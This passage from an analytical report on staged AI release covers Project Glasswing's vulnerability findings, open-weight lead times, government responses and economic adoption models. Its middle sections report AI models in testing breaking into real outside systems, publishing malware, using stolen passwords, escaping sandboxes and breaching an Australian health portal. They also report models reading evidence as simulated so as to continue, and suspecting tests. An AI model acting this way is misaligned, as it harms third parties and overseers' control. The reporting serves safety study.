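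Anthropic's partners had separately found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. The partners did the counting themselves, and outsiders could not see how many of the flaws had been fixed. Some reports mixed these figures with those from the open-source work. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* attributed the partners' 10,000 flaws to the 1,000 open-source projects and compared them with the 97 patches, of all severities, that the open-source work had produced.

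The work slowed down at every step that needed people. By late May, people had checked only 28 per cent of the severe candidate flaws. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed severe flaws. Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the severe flaws they knew about, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

The number of patches was low partly because most of the reports were only weeks old, and maintainers by convention get about 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but this average leaves out the slower ones that were still unpatched. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

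Companies repairing their own code were faster because they did not have to persuade a volunteer to read a stranger's report. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used one of Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks.

### Did the firms with access disclose more flaws?

The most thorough evaluation of Project Glasswing so far is Mosk's study of public records. A flaw disclosed by a company or researcher normally gets a number in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Mosk used all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, 720 flaws that appeared only in a Chinese national database, and two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

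He compared 13 firms with access, the 12 launch partners and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic already barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models, so none of them could join the programme. He counted each firm's disclosures for six months before and six months after the launch, and compared how fast they grew in the two groups. Suppose a firm with access went from 20 disclosures a month to 60, while a Chinese firm went from two to three. The first firm's disclosures tripled while the Chinese firm's grew by half, so he would estimate that access had doubled the first firm's disclosures.

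Mosk added one to each firm's monthly count of disclosed flaws, so that he could include months with none, and took the logarithm. He then removed each firm's usual level and any change common to all firms in that month. The remaining difference was 0.784. Since e<sup>0.784</sup> is about 2.2, firms with access disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than they otherwise would have, or about 36 more per firm each month, compared with an average of 29 before the launch.

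The additional flaws were not trivial, since disclosures of flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times. The firms' own security teams went from finding about four of the disclosed flaws per firm each month to 32. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were not releasing old reports they had kept back.

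Mosk also tested the method by pretending that the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. Adding Russian firms, which could not use Anthropic's models either, made almost no difference, but this was a weak check because the nine firms had disclosed only ten flaws in the whole period.

Mosk made another comparison, with 26 large firms outside China such as Adobe and Intel, which gave a smaller increase, about 40 per cent. He ended this comparison in May because Anthropic expanded the programme in June and some of these firms may have joined. The comparison with China gives similar increases for the first two months, April and May.

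The estimate of a larger increase after May therefore depends on a comparison with the Chinese firms alone. They had no access to Mythos Preview or any other Anthropic model, and Mosk notes that they could not use OpenAI's either. American firms could use newer public models during those months, and some firms outside the named group also disclosed far more flaws. Oracle, for example, went from disclosing about 28 a month before the launch to more than 700 a month between June and September. Oracle may have had access to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic never named most of the participants, or it may have used other tools. The study is good evidence that early access helped, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview caused the whole increase.

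Chinese firms also disclose flaws under different rules. Since 2021 they have had to report them to a ministry within two days, and the law restricts what they can share abroad. If China had tightened these rules in April 2026, Mosk's method would have wrongly counted the resulting drop in Chinese disclosures as a benefit of Mythos Preview. He found no sign of tightening. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, and more independent researchers received credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. But public records cannot show what the authorities kept secret.

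### Repair speed and attacks

Mosk found no evidence that the extra work slowed repairs. One of his measures used 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, had reported to software companies. Firms with access fixed these about as quickly as before, or faster, and a slowdown of more than 13 per cent was unlikely. The security teams of several versions of Linux, an open-source operating system, continued to pass on fixes with a median delay of one day.

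These measures cover only fixed and disclosed flaws, so they leave out any still waiting in a company's private queue. The partners reported more than 10,000 severe flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra public disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The queues may therefore have been long even though the published repairs looked fast.

More disclosures could also help attackers, who can use published flaws to break into computers whose owners have not installed the patch. Before the launch, attackers used 1.4 per cent of the firms' disclosed flaws within a month of publication. After it, this share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But Mosk found no change in the number of flaws attackers used relative to the large firms outside China. If attackers use five of 500 flaws one month and five of 1,000 the next, the share halves without making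 anyone safer.

Mosk writes in his abstract that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". He is more cautious in his detailed discussion, where he says that attackers were not using the extra flaws, but that the number of flaws they used before disclosure had not fallen. Attacks are also rare enough that six months of data could rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall. Many of the attacks in those months probably relied on flaws that attackers had found before April, so any benefit may take longer to appear.

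Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers, many of whom earn money by reporting flaws to companies. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' software found 57 per cent fewer flaws in it than the rest did, and about two and a half times as many in software from other firms outside China. They seem to have moved to code where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview. Firms without access may therefore have benefited indirectly, though part of the change had probably begun before the launch.

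### How many open-source flaws did maintainers fix?

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has criticised the programme for producing many findings but few fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by 2 November, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 as fixed. The trade press repeated the figure, and Poireault (2026) made the same criticism in his headline, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

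Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives a higher figure, 629, for the same date. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, the 217 are findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.

| | May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates of all severities | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
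| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, on the wider count | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The 629 patches amount to 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, but less than 2 per cent of the 37,966 candidates. The first percentage is the fairer measure of the maintainers' work, because they cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. The second is more informative about the programme as a whole, although some of the candidates are false alarms.

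Anthropic says that reviewers confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they checked. They checked only 6,376, about a sixth of the total, and the confirmed findings include flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't think worth fixing. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a larger problem with the severity ratings. Among flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings. A volunteer who sorts reports by the model's rating would have little idea which to read first.

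Waiting also wasted some work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic marked two findings as duplicates in early September but more than 1,600 by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reported findings repeated the company's earlier ones, and that it had stopped counting them.

In October Anthropic began offering maintainers an optional service that sends them findings no human has checked. This removes the wait for human review but gives maintainers more to read. By early November, 34 reports to the software project curl had become public. Curl's developers had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet judged the other nine. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, changed its rules in October to require people to report minor flaws in public. But he also credited Anthropic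 with finding a significant flaw that curl fixed that month, according to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026).

VulnCheck doubts that the flaws were very dangerous, because attackers had used only two of the 442 that it could trace to Anthropic. But in Mosk's data, attackers use only about 1 per cent of all disclosed flaws within two or three months, so one would expect only about four. VulnCheck also sells data about security flaws, and KIberblick points out that VulnCheck's article ends with an advertisement for its products. VulnCheck's main criticism still seems right for open-source software, where repairs fell far behind discoveries. It does not cover the repairs that Microsoft, Apple and the other partners made to their own products, which may have been the more important part of the programme.

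In January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure deadline for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter deadline may make maintainers work faster, but Anthropic also risks publishing flaws that they haven't had time to fix.

### How much time did the restriction buy?

The lead time can be dated from March, when some partners were already using the model, or from 7 April, when everyone else learned of it. It ended when people outside the programme could get a similar ability, and that date depends on which rival model counts as similar.

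| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Some partners are already using Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing |
| 23 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.5 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 16 June | Z.ai, a Chinese developer, releases the open-weight model GLM-5.2 |
| Around early September | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is available to download |

GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the announcement. AISI said that both it and Mythos Preview were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. But GPT-5.5 scored lower than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and OpenAI restricted dangerous uses in the public version. The release of an open-weight model is a better endpoint for measuring the defenders' head start, because people can remove the model's safeguards.

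AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models "preparation time" for defenders. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026, it estimated this gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as a model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI had fewer of these tests and considered them weaker evidence.

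Safeguards did little to hinder the open-weight models in these tests, which were also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's earlier models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming that open-weight developers would match the April jump so quickly. AISI and American officials later tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

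GLM-5.3 is the best available candidate for the endpoint. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers it the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos Preview. When he wrote this, a few weeks before 30 October, the model had been public for over a month, so it probably came out around the start of September. If he is right, the restriction gave the first partners about six months from March, the public about five months from the announcement, and the organisations that joined in June about three months. These estimates are rough because they depend on one writer's judgement of when the two models were equal.

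Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months. One open-weight model arrived after about three months. This suggests that defenders should not have relied on having until December, though one model does not refute a prediction about many companies.

In six months, a large company could search and repair much of its own code, but open-source maintainers needed longer at the rate they were working. Around the time GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's wider count showed 421 patches, while thousands of findings still had to be checked or reported.

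### The attacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks rose soon afterwards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had begun to rise in September. It said that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins to computer systems in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-assisted campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide, according to Newsweek.

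Nobody has shown that Mythos Preview contributed to these attacks. The timing and the British account fit the spread of open-weight models better, but don't show which models attackers used. Some attacks would have happened without AI. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves took over one of Binance's AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI.

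People also used the name "Black October" for a run of serious flaws that became public that month. Defenders may have found these flaws first, so the disclosures do not necessarily mean there were attacks. Lambert thought the reported strain on security teams might even be a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing software.

Before the worst of October, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. His evidence was that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. He later said he was nervous about this view, though he still largely held it.

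One weakness in his comparison is that GLM-5.3 arrived after software companies had spent five or six months using Mythos Preview to look for flaws. A quiet September could mean that the danger was always small, or that the repairs had reduced it. The same uncertainty affects the opposite argument. Attacks rose in the autumn despite the restriction, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it.

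### Who was left out, and who chose

Anthropic chose the first partners itself. It named 12, including itself, all with headquarters in the United States, and did not name the more than 40 other organisations that joined at the launch. Choosing companies such as Microsoft and Apple made practical sense, because repairs to their software protect customers everywhere. But a safer web browser did little for a power company with its own unusual control software.

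Anthropic partly corrected this on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It acknowledged that the first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. It chose organisations where an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to use limited access, but it favours large organisations and would exclude a small hospital, even though an attack there could be disastrous for patients.

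The programme also excluded independent researchers, although they found a large share of the flaws that companies fixed. Willison, who was outside the programme, thought this was a reasonable trade-off for giving trusted teams extra time. Open-source maintainers could apply for access, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The donation was small compared with the $100 million in free use of its models that Anthropic offered participants, even though the main shortage was people's time.

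Excluding Chinese firms could have effects outside China. Mosk found that the attacked Chinese products were mostly routers and cameras, which attackers take over in large numbers and use together. Many of these devices are probably in other countries, so a flaw that a Chinese manufacturer misses can also hurt people there. Anthropic had reasons not to give a powerful hacking tool to companies under Chinese control, but excluding them reduced security somewhat. It could still have reported flaws in their products without giving them the model.

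In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to such models. In October it let security professionals apply for three levels of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. By then, in Lambert's judgement, anyone could download a comparable model.

### The US government's response

Mythos Preview influenced officials unusually quickly. US Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the largest American banks about it within days of the announcement, according to reports cited by Mosk. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity.

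The order set up a way for the government to get early access to powerful models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use secret tests to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners". Officials had until 1 August to design the process, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days.

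The order also addressed the slow part of Project Glasswing. It called for a clearinghouse by 2 July to coordinate searches for flaws, check the findings and manage the distribution of patches to industries such as healthcare and banking, as Hayes, Jolson and colleagues explain in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A clearinghouse suited the problem better than early access did, because finding flaws was no longer the main constraint.

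Press accounts connect the order to Mythos Preview. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says the model had caused concern in Washington and Brussels since April. Giving trusted partners early access also resembles Project Glasswing. Powell's warning shows that senior officials were already worried about this model. The influence is therefore clearer than in most earlier cases, such as the Office of Technology Assessment's work on polygraphs.

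Under the order, the developer and the government select trusted partners together, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Anthropic had first chosen the recipients alone. Foreign governments have no role in the selection. The European Commission had only just reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos Preview, on 1 June.

The order was voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes its explicit statement that it created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were newer than Mythos Preview. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

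Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. It notes that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that knows the government can suspend its product has good reason to agree to a nominally voluntary review.

The withdrawal showed that a government can reverse the release of a hosted model within days. But the government's decisions are hard to examine because the tests that determine which models count are secret, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

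## Incidents in testing and internal use, before public release

Project Glasswing controlled who outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview. This kind of staged access limits only harm that begins with release. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that models in testing or internal use had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Where the incidents happened

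| Developer | What happened | Setting | Public from (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face | Test | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Claude models entered outside systems in four separate incidents | Test | 30 July (three), September (one) |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet | Test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 4 August |
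| Meta | A model broke into another company | Test | August |
| Google | Gemini broke into three companies | Test | September |
| OpenAI | An agent broke into an Australian government health portal | Inside the company | 24 September |

The Meta and Google rows are based on CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

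Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how tests of hacking ability reached real systems. In these tests, Anthropic gives a model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that there was no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left one open. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and took data from it. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the program in about an hour, including one at a security company, and the model used stolen passwords to go further into that company's systems.

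These models ran without the public versions' safeguards because the tests were meant to measure their full capabilities. Anthropic later concluded that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the first three incidents. Even a very cautious public release would therefore probably not have revealed the problem.

According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, OpenAI's Hugging Face incident also began as a test of maximum hacking ability, and the models tested included an internal prototype. The models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after the intrusion was under control and the FBI knew about it (iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).

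The Australian case is harder to classify. The agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, assumed the research had a commercial purpose. But OpenAI found the incident while reviewing training and evaluation runs, which suggests the agent was being trained or tested rather than working for the company's staff.

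None of the six incidents in the table involved a public product, so staging public access could not have limited any of them. They are not evidence against using staging to limit harms that arise from public use, such as pupils' reliance on ChatGPT.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

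Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and took both public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

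The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese, who was in New York, told the public about the breach after a phone call with Sam Altman.

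| Stage | Dates (2026) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| From the record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

News of the breach therefore took 83 days to reach any public institution, and 92 to reach people who could decide on a national response. A legal duty to report could have shortened the second stage. If OpenAI had faced a 15-day limit like the EU's for high-risk systems, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard two weeks earlier. Such a duty would not have shortened the first and longest stage, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach. Shortening that stage requires developers to monitor their agents while the agents are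 running. The last nine days of delay occurred within the government, though an email to a tips inbox was a poor way to announce the first known breach of its systems by an AI agent.

The delay did little damage in this case. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the files contained "aggregated medical statistics" and no individual's data (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached!* that the incident might also have affected three other government systems. But OpenAI would have been just as unaware of a more serious theft until it looked, because the harmlessness of the data was not the reason it took 54 days.

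On 10 November, 47 days after the public learned of the breach, the government announced a plan for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Companies would also have to keep security controls in place both after releasing a model and while developing it (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)), which is the stage at which this breach happened.

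The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. One suggests a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes another, which is only to "consider" compulsory incident reporting within a fixed time. The government has not published the review.

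This political response was fast compared with the earlier cases, and its cause is unusually clear. The response is still a plan, with legislation expected in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models.

### What tests before release can detect

Tests are better at measuring what a model can do when asked than at predicting what it will do unasked. In its September assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended). It had never run a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

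Anthropic then built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The behaviour was easy to produce once testers knew which situation to create. OpenAI's tests had missed GPT-4o's flattery in the same way.

Anthropic took longer to explain the behaviour than to find it. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, since the models had written in their reasoning that everything they saw was simulated. By September it had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. One type of monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning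 after the event, would have missed the incident because it also accepted that reasoning.

Many recent models also show signs of suspecting that they are in a test. AISI examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that it considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Suspicion alone does not prove that a model's behaviour changes, but if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

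The Mythos 5 incident raises the reverse problem, since the model attacked real systems while reasoning that they were simulated. Bad test results are therefore also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's replication, the two newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the models' 30 per cent result applies to the real world.

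METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined how much assurance this evidence provides. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

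If the reassurance rests on a model's limited ability, each stronger model has to be assessed again. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Outsiders can also study internal use before anything goes wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered a four-week period that ended about three months before the Medicare breach, so specialists already knew about the general type of risk.

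### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits that would apply before a model's public release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was mainly worried that AI models could soon build stronger versions of themselves without human involvement. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and this period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, points out that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

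The 14-day wait delays one internal use of a model, but it would amount to staging only if somebody examined the model during that time and could extend the wait. Some of the 2026 incidents also took longer than 14 days to discover. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion in about a week, but it took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about three months to find its April incidents. Anthropic has since added real-time monitors that reliably caught these behaviours in tests, so two weeks may now reveal more. The wait would not have applied to an agent researching medical spending or to a hacking exercise, because neither was improving a later model.

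*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes other measures that would cover more of what happens inside a company. Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. At OpenAI, they could have asked in June what the company's agents were doing, whereas the public had no way to know the agents existed.

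OpenAI's call for shared standards comes closer to staging in one respect, because it would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The requirement applies to building stronger models, so it would take effect before public release. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, thought the proposal amounted to having no limits at all. How much it would limit developers depends on where the thresholds are and who judges the safeguards. The proposal also stages capability but not use, so a developer might still immediately use a model that had passed a threshold for thousands of internal tasks.

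A closer equivalent of staged release would start a new model offline, then let a few employees use it, and later connect it to the internet, with someone reading the records before each step. Anthropic has adopted one part of this by requiring outside partners to meet set conditions before they run an unreleased model without its hacking safeguards.

### Does disclosure answer the objection?

A defender of learning by doing could reply that companies found, disclosed and acted on these incidents. The events of July support this. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic found three incidents by 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It later widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

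The companies also changed their practices, and few of the institutions in the earlier cases learned as much in half a year. Anthropic added tests for the behaviours it had missed, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out further changes a month after the first disclosure. In September OpenAI announced a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, and paused training after a model escaped its test environment and reached the internet. The known damage was small, and Australia is preparing a law.

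Developers began learning from these incidents late and partly by chance. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January, but the company missed it in its first search and found it only in August. Anthropic might not have searched that summer without OpenAI's disclosure. Of the three organisations in the July report, the two that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported them. Most of these disclosures were also voluntary, and a developer that never searches its records has no incidents to disclose.

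The affected organisations learned of the capability only after a model had used it on them, whereas Project Glasswing's partners had months to prepare. Learning from incidents like these is tolerable as long as the first of each kind is mild. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' ability was limited, which suggests that developers cannot count on mild first incidents for long.

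## Economic models of when to adopt and when to wait

Economists have used mathematical models to work out when a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. They distinguish two ways of discovering harm. In learning by doing, the chance of discovery rises with use. In learning by waiting, it rises with research or time, regardless of how many people use the technology. Staged deployment relies mainly on learning by doing, and technology assessment mainly on learning by waiting.

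The models lead to different advice, mostly because economists make different assumptions about how people learn and whether they can stop using the technology afterwards.

### A model with two periods

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a government that decides how widely its society should use AI in each of two periods. In the first period, it chooses the share x of society that uses AI, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone). Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. If AI turns out to be harmful, full adoption also causes damage d in each period. The damage is larger than the benefit, so the government would stop adoption if it knew AI was harmful. It initially believes that AI is harmful with probability µ. It values the second period slightly less than the first, by a factor δ.

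If AI is harmful, the government notices by the end of the first period with a probability equal to the share of society exposed to it. A trial on a tenth of society therefore has a one in ten chance of revealing the harm.

If the government sees no harm in the first period, it should be more confident that AI is safe, but not certain. The probability that AI is harmful and nobody notices is µ(1 − x), and the total probability of seeing no harm is 1 − µx. The government should therefore revise its estimate of the probability that AI is harmful to µ(1 − x)/(1 − µx). If its initial estimate was 20 per cent (µ = 0.2) and half of society used AI (x = 0.5), its new estimate would be 0.1/0.9, or about 11 per cent.

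Suppose, for example, that b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A government that could learn nothing would then adopt AI only if µ were below b/d, or 0.25.

### If people can stop using it

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. The expected value of choosing x is

x(b − µd) + δ[(1 − µx)b − µ(1 − x)d]

The first term is the benefit minus the expected damage in the first period. The square brackets contain the same calculation for the second period, when everyone uses AI unless the government has noticed a harm. If the amount in brackets is negative, the government abandons AI and gets zero for that period.

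With µ = 0.2, the expected value is 0.18 + 0.74x. This rises with x, so the government should adopt AI fully (x = 1), which gives 0.92. Without learning, full adoption in both periods would give only 0.38.

When µ = 0.3, AI does more harm than good on average, and full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But the government will know by the second period whether AI is harmful. There is a 70 per cent chance that it is not, which makes the second period worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The total is 0.43, so full adoption is still the best choice. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* says this turns the precautionary argument "on its head", because the possibility of harm becomes a reason to adopt AI sooner.

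### If people cannot stop

Now suppose that anyone who starts using AI is stuck with it, though the government can still refuse to extend it to everyone else. The expected value is the same as before, minus

δµx²(d − b)

The x is squared because wider use raises both the chance of discovering a harm and the number of people who can no longer escape it.

With µ = 0.2, the value is now 0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x². The best choice is x = 0.74/1.08, or about 0.69, which is worth 0.43. Full adoption is worth 0.38, the same as without learning, because it would reveal any harm for certain but too late for anyone to use the information.

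Learning can justify some irreversible use of AI even when AI is harmful on average, but only within a narrow range of µ. At µ = 0.27, a trial on about 45 per cent of society is worth 0.07. Above about µ = 0.29, no trial is worthwhile. At µ = 0.3, even the best trial, which would cover about 38 per cent of society, has an expected loss of 0.07, so the government should never adopt AI.

The January 2024 manuscript contains algebraic slips. It gives the highest µ at which reversible adoption is worthwhile as (1 + δ)b/(d − δb), which is 0.61 in this example. Gans's own payoffs give (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), or 0.39. At µ = 0.5, following the printed formula would mean full adoption at an expected loss of 0.55. For irreversible adoption, the printed formula gives an adoption level of 0.94 instead of 0.69 when µ = 0.2. It also puts the µ at which adoption should fall to zero at 0.33, because it omits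 the comparison with never adopting AI. The slips do not affect Gans's general conclusions, which Gans (2025) repeats in the abstract of the version published in Economic Policy.

### If study can find harms too

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers can discover a harm without anyone adopting the technology. Suppose that they find half of all real harms by the end of the first period, and that using the technology reveals nothing extra. With µ = 0.2 and irreversible adoption, waiting is worth 0.45 and full adoption 0.38. The government should therefore wait, then adopt AI if researchers have found no harm.

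Gans treats the two kinds of learning separately, but his payoffs can also be used to analyze them together. Suppose studying the technology finds half of real harms and using it reveals a share x of the rest. With µ = 0.2, the value is 0.45 + 0.2x − 0.27x², which is highest at about x = 0.37.

| How society learns | Best x if µ = 0.2 | Value | Best x if µ = 0.3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
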